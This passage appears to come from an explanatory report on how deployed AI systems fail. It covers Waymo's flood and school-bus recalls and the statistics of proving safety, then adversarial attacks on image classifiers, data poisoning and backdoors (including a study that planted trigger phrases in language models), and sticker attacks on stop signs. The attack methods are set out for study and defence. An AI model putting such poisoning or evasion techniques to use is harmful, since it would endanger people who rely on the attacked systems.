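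Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, which The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) described as the company's whole American fleet. Waymo owns all the cars, so the recall was a formal report of a safety defect and its plan to correct it, and no cars went to a garage.

### A hazard detected and misjudged

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road. The fault was therefore in how the cars responded to a hazard they had detected, unlike the Teslas whose cameras could not see through fog or glare.

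The filing gives no cause. One plausible explanation is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, because another car may hit the stopped one from behind. Suppose the car estimates a probability *q* that the water is impassable. Driving into impassable water costs *L*, and stopping costs *C* whether or not the water was passable. Stopping is the better choice when:

$$qL>C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q>\frac{C}{L}$$

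If driving into a flood is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *q* exceeds 0.2%. If the risk of a rear-end collision makes a needless stop ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 2%. Software that overestimates the danger of stopping, or underestimates the danger of water, will drive into floods it has correctly detected.

Estimating *q* accurately is also hard. Cameras and lidar detect the surface of the water, but the danger depends on its depth and speed, and about a foot of fast-flowing water can carry away a small car. A cautious threshold also causes many needless stops, since 499 in 500 of the pools that only just reach the 0.2% threshold are passable.

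### Narrowing the operating domain

Waymo's first remedy took effect on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to bar the cars from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This reduced the number of floods the cars would meet but did not change how they behaved in a flood.

Waymo could apply this approach to every car within hours, without retraining a model, risking new faults elsewhere or first working out why the car had driven on. Keeping a car away from a hazard it handles badly is also one way to make a system safer than its learned parts, as the National Academies recommended.

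But the restriction depends on predicting where the water will be. On 20 May, a month after the restriction took effect, storms flooded roads in Atlanta, and another empty Waymo drove into the water and got stuck. The company told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that the flooding had begun before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding with another cause, such as a burst water main, which no weather forecast could predict.

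If Waymo's monitoring gives warning of nine floods in ten, restrictions can prevent at most nine encounters in ten. A larger fleet would offset some of that reduction, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand about fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles. With five times as many cars on similar roads, the remaining tenth would amount to half the encounters the current fleet would have without restrictions.

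After the Atlanta storm, Waymo narrowed the domain further by halting service in five cities. It also said it was working on more software updates for flooded roads, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

The same problem occurred again in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo said it had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet in advance (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*), but it did not pause the service until about 11 am. By then water was coming out of manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support staff.

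Waymo acted earlier for the next storms, pausing all service in the city from 4 am on 23 November. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the pause was to continue indefinitely. Stopping early avoids stranded cars, but it leaves people without the service, needlessly if the forecast is wrong. If the storm does come, some of them will drive through it themselves.

### Teaching the car to handle a flood

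The alternative is to change what the car does when it reaches water. In San Antonio, staying out of the water would have been enough. The car had already detected the water, so this may be a smaller change than training it to recognise something new.

The Oak Street car did stop for the water, but this does not show that Waymo had corrected the defect, because the recall concerned faster roads and the cars may always have stopped for water on city streets. It does show the drawback of a fallback that only stops the car. Turning round or choosing the shallowest lane would be better, but the car would have to judge the water's depth. Even pulling over can go wrong. One passenger in Atlanta told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park.

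A car that responds well to water would also be protected from burst water mains and flash floods that come without warning. But developers would need many examples of floods to train and test it, and floods are rare. It is therefore sensible to restrict the cars first and improve them later, provided that developers do improve them.

On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and told the company to submit an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, and was still managing floods largely by suspending its service.

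### School buses, closed lanes and dark traffic lights

Flooded high-speed roads were probably at least partly novel inputs, since few training drives would have included them. Some of Waymo's other recent failures happened in situations that its engineers had plainly anticipated.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo had also designed the cars not to hold up buses. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it off. The situation was familiar and the cars recognised it correctly, but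 they responded wrongly. In one case in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a pupil was crossing.

Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 of them in December. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after that date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

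The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The fault was active for about two months, and the period after the update may be much longer. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next ten, for example, most would have happened after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 70%. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change. The later incidents do show that the update did not eliminate the problem.

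In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported six occasions in April 2026 when its cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and drove into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the cars entered because they did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Roadworks are common, but their layouts vary so much that a particular arrangement of cones may still be novel.

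Waymo again responded first by narrowing the domain, this time by restricting freeway driving. It then updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November. None of these incidents caused a collision or injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles.

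Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. When a power cut in December 2025 put out the lights across a large part of San Francisco, so many cars asked at once that some stood waiting and blocked traffic. A single dark light was a familiar input, but the number of them was new, and the human fallback failed. A remote team sized for occasional requests cannot keep up when a flood or power cut affects many cars at once.

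### Fewer crashes than human drivers

These failures are only part of Waymo's record. In September 2026 the company said its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Rivers repeats this figure alongside the November recalls.

Waymo's researchers set out a method for such comparisons in an earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They divided the number of crashes involving driverless Waymos, whoever was at fault, by the miles driven. For the human rate they used police crash records and traffic data from the same areas, adjusted for minor crashes that people do not report. They compared the rates for 11 types of crash. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions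 than human drivers did.

A poor choice of benchmark alone can't easily explain differences that large. Even if the benchmark had been double the true human rate, an apparent reduction of 92% would still have meant a true reduction of 84%. The main objection is that Waymo collected the data on its own cars, chose the comparison and employed the researchers, although the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* reviewed the paper before publishing it.

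A comparison of crash rates between Waymo's cars and human drivers also has to cover the same conditions. When Waymo parks its fleet in a storm, people keep driving, and their storm crashes raise the human rate. The more Waymo limits where and when its cars drive, the more important it is to limit the human benchmark in the same way. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected that the cars had not driven enough miles to establish whether they cause fewer deaths.

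Counts of injury crashes also miss much of what went wrong in the recalls, because the car in the San Antonio creek was empty and Waymo reported no collisions in connection with the school-bus fault. A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA is examining that crash separately.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths on the road are so rare that even a long record without one proves little. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of none in *n* miles is then:

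$$P(\text{no fatal crash})=e^{-rn}$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

$$r_{\text{upper}}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND used an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate below this average, a fleet needs 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a fatal crash. If one occurs, the 3 becomes 4.74 and the fleet needs about 435 million miles.

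Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that pace they would have reached about 245 million by early December 2026. The fleet has grown since October 2025, so the total is probably higher and may have passed 275 million.

The total alone would not be enough to judge the cars' safety, because the American average includes rural roads and fast highways, where deaths are more common per mile than on city streets. A city taxi should therefore have to beat a lower rate. If that rate were half the American average, the fleet would need to drive twice as many miles to show that it had done so.

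The formula also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Waymo changes its software often, and the school-bus fault appeared with one release. The miles that earlier versions had driven safely past school buses were no evidence about the new one. A strict evaluator would count only the latest version's miles, but no version would last long enough to gather 275 million, so evaluators have to assume that most of the system's behaviour carries over from one release to the next.

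Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to tell whether a fleet has reduced them. Suppose a fleet had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40, a reduction of 95%. Allowing for chance in the count of two, the true reduction lies between about 82% and 99%, so chance alone cannot explain the improvement.

### A good average with a dangerous gap

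A fleet's crash rate is a sum over the situations it meets:

$$R=\sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

Here *w* is how often situation *s* occurs per mile, and *p* is the probability of a serious crash each time it occurs. A situation with a very small *w* adds little to the total even if *p* is high.

In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet has one on ordinary roads. The fleet also meets a flooded high-speed road once every ten million miles, and one in ten of these encounters ends in a serious crash. Over 100 million miles, that means ten floods and one extra crash. The fleet's total of two crashes is still 90% below the human figure. But a passenger whose taxi reaches such a road has a one in ten chance of a serious crash, the same risk a human driver accumulates over 500,000 ordinary miles.

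The average can also change quickly, even if the cars don't. In a year with ten times as many floods, the same fleet would have ten flood crashes and one ordinary crash, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 90% to 45%.

A gap of this kind is not a reason to prefer human drivers overall, since people misjudge floods too. Barmann reports that firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars in floodwater on the morning when Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco. But unlike an individual driver's mistake, one car's mistake may be repeated across a fleet, because the cars run much the same software. The published averages do not show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on flooded roads, which is the useful comparison here.

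### Testing conditions that seldom occur

Engineers can study a rare condition by creating it. In a *scenario test*, they set up a situation on a closed track or in simulation and decide in advance what counts as a pass. A flood scenario might place water beyond a bend on a 40 mph road and require the car to stop before the water. In simulation, engineers can run the scenario thousands of times with different water depths, lighting, car speeds and following traffic.

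The upper bound of 3/*n* applies to test runs as well as miles, so if a car completes 300 varied runs without a failure, there is 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. If cars met such a flood once in ten million miles, collecting 300 encounters on real roads would take three billion miles, or about 29 years at two million miles a week.

Recordings from the road are good starting points for tests. Engineers could replay the sensor data from San Antonio to a new version of the software and see whether it brakes. If it does, the recording no longer matches what the car would see, because the real car kept moving. A simulator then has to generate the view from the car's new position and the behaviour of the traffic behind it.

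The result depends on how closely the simulation matches real conditions. Simulated water may reflect light differently from real water, and a model could learn to recognise one and miss the other. The 1% bound applies only to the mix of cases that engineers chose to simulate. Simulation can estimate *p* for a listed situation, but engineers need real driving to find out how often the situation occurs and which situations are missing from the list.

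A test can also have the wrong criterion for passing. A test that required only slowing down at water would have passed the car in San Antonio. A school bus test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault, which appeared only when the car started moving again.

Repeating the same scenarios for every release can catch faults that a change introduces, such as the August 2025 fault. According to NHTSA's recall report, Waymo tested its school-bus correction and deployed it "following successful validation". Its cars continued to pass stopped buses afterwards, so the validation had not covered every way the behaviour could go wrong.

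## Deliberate attacks: training image classifiers to resist them

Nobody deliberately caused the failures of Epic's, Tesla's and Waymo's systems. Researchers have studied deliberate attacks mainly on a much simpler task, CIFAR-10, in which a classifier sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten categories, such as horse, dog and ship. Each photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values, one for each of three colours at every pixel. Under the usual threat model, the attacker has a complete copy of the classifier and may change every value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

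An *adversarial example* is an altered picture that causes a classifier to make an error. It usually looks like the original to a person, but an ordinary classifier gets almost every such picture wrong. This classification task has no safety role of its own, but a defence that fails on it is unlikely to protect a camera that detects pedestrians, because that camera's pictures have far more pixel values for an attacker to change.

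### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If *w* is a weight, δ the change to its input and ε the largest change allowed, the score can move by at most:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\delta_i\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

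Here *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight. The attacker reaches this maximum by raising every input whose weight is positive and lowering every input whose weight is negative. The limit ε on each change stays the same for larger pictures, but the total effect grows with *n*.

Suppose a linear model answers "dog" if the score is above zero and "horse" if it is below, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 8 levels are about 0.031. The attacker can move the score by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, which is enough to change the model's answer from "horse" to "dog" for an image with a score of −0.5. If the 3,072 changes are the same size but in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only 0.017.

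Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises with each brightness value, and moves every value one step in the direction that raises the loss. One CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87% of the resulting pictures, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers. A system that uses its fallback only when confidence is low would have missed most of these errors.

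The linear explanation is incomplete. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many of them. The gradient at the original picture is therefore a poor approximation of the gradient along the rest of the path, so stronger attacks take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

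### Training against the worst case

*Adversarial training* uses such attacks to produce the training pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated its aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The expression after the minimum is the adversarial loss, with *S* as the set of allowed changes, and training looks for the parameters θ that make it as low as possible. For CIFAR-10, the training program worked as follows:

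1. It took a batch of training pictures and shifted every brightness value by a random amount within the limit of 8 levels.
2. It calculated the gradient and moved every value 2 levels in the direction that raised the loss.
3. It pulled back any value that was now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 until it had made seven moves.
5. It adjusted the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels, and went on to the next batch.

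For example, if a value is originally 120 and the attack starts it at 125, two upward moves would take it to 129, and step 3 would return it to 128. The program has to run a new attack on each batch because every adjustment to the network changes its weak points.

With ordinary training, the network classified 95.2% of clean pictures correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, but the network now resisted many attacks:

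| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| Seven steps | 50.0% |
| Twenty steps | 45.8% |

Accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, so the true worst-case accuracy could be lower than 45.8%. To check, Mądry and colleagues attacked a few pictures from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses were all similar, which suggests that more attacks of this kind would not have raised the loss much. Only a certificate, such as those for the ACAS Xu networks, could rule out an altered picture with a higher loss.

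Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on attacked images. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut a network's error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random changes of the same size left it at 86.2%. Training on attacked images also helps little if the attack is weak. Mądry and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained against the one-step attack overfitted to it and had no resistance to attacks with several steps.

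### Defences that failed

Many other defences appeared to work until someone attacked them more carefully. A common reason was that the defence hid the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding step when calculating the gradient.

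*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks on nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences failed. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), accuracy under the new attacks was between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and 55% for the other. Some of the seven had originally been combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences without it.

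In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences. The developers had already tried *adaptive attacks*, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, but not thoroughly enough. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Detecting adversarial examples, so that the system can switch to a fallback, has proved no easier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an early study in which Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. An attacker who knows about a detector can search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

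### A common test

Developers who test their own defence have little incentive to find the attack that breaks it, and they may choose poor attack settings without noticing. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two follow the gradient in steps, each with a different loss function, and halve the step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help. It doesn't use the gradient, so it still works when a defence hides it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

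Gradients can easily vanish by accident. In one of their examples, a defended CIFAR-10 network produced scores so extreme that the computer rounded almost every gradient to zero, and a standard attack failed. Dividing all the scores by the same constant changed none of the network's answers but made the attack work much better.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 defended classifiers from 35 papers. All but two were less accurate under attack than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that now ranks more than 120 models by their AutoAttack results.

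A standard test makes results comparable, but developers can also tune their defences to it. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that builds an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. This result partly contradicts Tramèr and colleagues, because it shows that a program can adapt an attack to some extent. It also shows that AutoAttack can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. For this reason, the organisers of RobustBench accept adaptive attacks from outside researchers and report the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

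### The best scores and the limits of scale

In 2024, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tested whether larger networks and more data could solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted formulas to the results. In one of these, the loss *L* of a network with *N* parameters trained on *D* pictures is:

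$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but *E* remains. Better synthetic pictures lower both *B* and *E*, so the quality of the data matters as well as the quantity. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) notes that researchers often add tens of millions of synthetic ones.

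Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas to choose the sizes, then trained a network on 500 million mostly synthetic pictures. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. But the formulas predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest network they trained and assumes that training methods do not improve.

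Part of the remaining error may be a fault in the test. The attacked network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed the altered versions to three people and to GPT-4, a general-purpose model. They judged that 727 of these pictures no longer clearly showed their labelled category. In about 280 of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a dog in an altered picture of a horse. Assuming the people would have recognised every picture the network got right, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This is a rough estimate, because the three people belonged to the research team and also made some mistakes on the unaltered versions. Without the 727 pictures, the network's accuracy under attack was 79.49%.

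Progress since then has been slow. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 75.28% by modifying a network after training. When a value inside the network is close to its average over the training data, the method replaces it with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit and hardly affects clean accuracy. It also makes the gradient zero near the average, which could hide some adversarial examples from attacks that follow the gradient. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack partly guards against this, but an attack designed for the method would be a better check.

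This network was still the most robust on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers with undefended ones. Its clean accuracy was 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best undefended classifier, so it made about thirteen times as many errors on ordinary pictures. Under attack, it still got one picture in four wrong.

The comparison with the best undefended classifier overstates the loss of accuracy from the defence, because that classifier may have a better design. When Bunzel matched each defended CIFAR-10 classifier with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average gap fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points. The loss also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the average gap between matched classifiers was 17.5 points.

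### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

Two papers from 2026 criticise the use of a fixed test as evidence of safety. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) mainly criticises leaderboards for using a single attack size. Suppose model A classifies 70% of pictures correctly when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, but only 20% when the limit is 16. Model B classifies 65% correctly at 8 levels and 50% at 16. A leaderboard that tests at 8 levels ranks A first, although B is much safer against an attacker who makes slightly more visible changes.

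Such reversals happen with real defences. When Scionis and colleagues varied the attack size on ten ImageNet classifiers, each moved at least two places in the ranking. They propose finding the smallest change to each picture that causes a misclassification, which gives a curve of accuracy against attack size. Their sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they kept for testing, so AutoAttack had not found the worst case for those either.

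*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists "a fixed attack suite represents safety" among the field's high-risk assumptions, because new attacks routinely defeat defences that passed earlier tests. Talluri also tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench against other types of change, such as large changes to a few pixels. On average, accuracy was 23.5 points lower under the most harmful type than under the type the models had trained against. The exact figure means little because it depends on how large a change the tester allows for each type. The models have this weakness because the inner maximum used in training covers only the changes in *S*.

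When they introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein called it a minimal test for new defences. People who attack real systems need not keep their changes small, as attacks on road signs and cars have shown.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In the task they analyzed, each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each example also has many weak features, which are random numbers with a variance of 1 and an average shifted slightly from zero toward the correct class.

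A classifier might use 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1. Each feature alone is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. For class +1, this average is centred two standard deviations above zero, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 moves that centre from 0.02 to −0.02, two standard deviations on the wrong side. The sign is now right only 2.3% of the time. The same attack changes the strong feature from 1 to 0.96 at worst, which leaves its sign alone. The rule with the highest possible clean accuracy gives weight to both kinds of feature, and it fares almost as badly as the weak features alone:

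| Rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Best combination for clean data | 99.2% | under 10% |

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the attacker can change each feature by at least twice the weak features' average, then:

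$$\text{clean accuracy}\ge 1-\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from pictures that the classifier cannot tell apart. Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog". The attack gives a cat the weak features of a dog but leaves its strong feature indicating "cat". The result looks exactly like an unaltered dog whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Only 5% of unaltered dogs look like this, but 95% of attacked cats do, a share 19 times as large. A classifier that answers "dog" for these pictures is therefore right about that 5% of unaltered dogs but wrong about that 95% of attacked cats.

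Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs do not resemble this model, because real image classes lie far apart. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any brightness value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual attack size of 0.031.

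If every possible picture in one class is at least 2*r* from every picture in the others, a perfect classifier exists for attacks up to size *r*. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest picture. After an attack of size *r*, the input is still within *r* of its own class and at least *r* from any other class. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods rather than from the data.

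Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is weakest where it extends from the pictures in a collection to every possible picture. Samples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same distance test. With 10,000 random features, any two examples in a realistic sample differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, a hundred times the attack size, yet the theorem still establishes a trade-off. A large distance between sampled pictures therefore cannot rule out a trade-off. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof also needs a complete list of the pictures in each class, which no developer has.

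Livermore's altered horses are further evidence that the classes may not be fully separate. If a change of 8 levels can make a horse look like a dog to most people, then some pictures that deserve different labels are very close together. If such pictures never come from a camera, a classifier could resist these changes and still be perfect on real photographs. But it would have to answer "horse" when people see a dog, which a safety engineer probably should not want.

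Results on CIFAR-10 give some support to Yang and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2024, the best networks trained to resist attacks improved from 87.3% to 93.6% accuracy on clean pictures and from 45.8% to 75.3% under attack, even though the later attack figure comes from a harsher test. The early networks were therefore far from the limit set by any unavoidable trade-off. A designer choosing a classifier now still faces a trade-off, because nobody has trained one that combines the best clean accuracy with high accuracy under attack.

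### Sabotaged training data

An attacker can also interfere before training ends through *data poisoning*, which means adding or altering training examples so that the finished model fails. Some poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which developers are likely to notice. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Suppose someone adds a small yellow square to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and labels all 500 "ship". The network learns that a yellow square means "ship", much as the pneumonia model could learn to recognise a hospital's scanner. The clean test pictures contain no yellow squares, so accuracy on them hardly changes and doesn't reveal this backdoor. AutoAttack would probably miss it too, because drawing the square changes some pixel values by far more than 8 levels. For the same reason, adversarial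 training against small changes gives no assurance against the backdoor.

Developers who collect their own pictures can control who handles them, but they have much less control over text or pictures from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a large language model stays nearly constant as the training data grows. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a rare trigger phrase with meaningless text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to supply a certain share of the training data, so that larger collections would be harder to poison.

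About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The experiments did not include image classifiers, and they do not show whether so few documents would be enough for sabotage more complex than gibberish or for much larger models. They are still a good reason not to rely on the size of a data set for protection.

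Developers can defend against backdoors by recording where each part of the training data came from, restricting who can change it, and searching it for unusual repeated patterns. They can also compare the model with one trained on a smaller, trusted dataset. None of these measures guarantees that the model has no backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger may never include it in a test.

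## Deliberate attacks on the road: altered traffic signs and production cars

Attacks on CIFAR-10 change the pixel values in an image file. An attacker at the roadside usually has no access to the images a car takes and can change only what is in front of its camera. Such a change must work from many distances and angles and in varying light. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether any attack could do this reliably.

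### A stop sign with stickers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested attacks on stop signs. They trained two classifiers, one on 17 common types of American sign and one on German signs with American stop signs swapped in. The classifiers correctly identified 91% and 95.7% of ordinary test pictures, respectively. Using full knowledge of both classifiers, the researchers looked for a single alteration that would cause a stop sign to be classified as a particular speed limit sign in many different photographs.

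In the laboratory, they photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. For the road test, they fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame of the video. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as the chosen speed limit.

| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory | Moving car |
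|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers, abstract pattern | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers imitating graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers, abstract pattern | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The experiment showed that an altered sign could keep fooling a classifier as distance and angle changed. It did not demonstrate an attack on a car, because no vehicle acted on the classifiers' answers and the researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With random cropping, the stickers produced the chosen speed limit in 70% of pictures on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, although in total 90% and 100% of the answers were still wrong.

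A car also needs a detector to find the sign in a view of the whole street. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that these stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved version that fooled one of them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described attacks that consistently fooled the speed-limit recognition in a commercial car under real driving conditions, which its authors believed was a first.

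### Signs that a car remembers

In later tests on commercial systems, some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but that success did not generalise. Overall success rates were much lower than the research results had suggested.

One reason is that an attack can depend too closely on the model used to design it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-tested an older attack that makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. The attack succeeded in 98.6% of cases against the detector it was built on, but in under 5% against most of the others.

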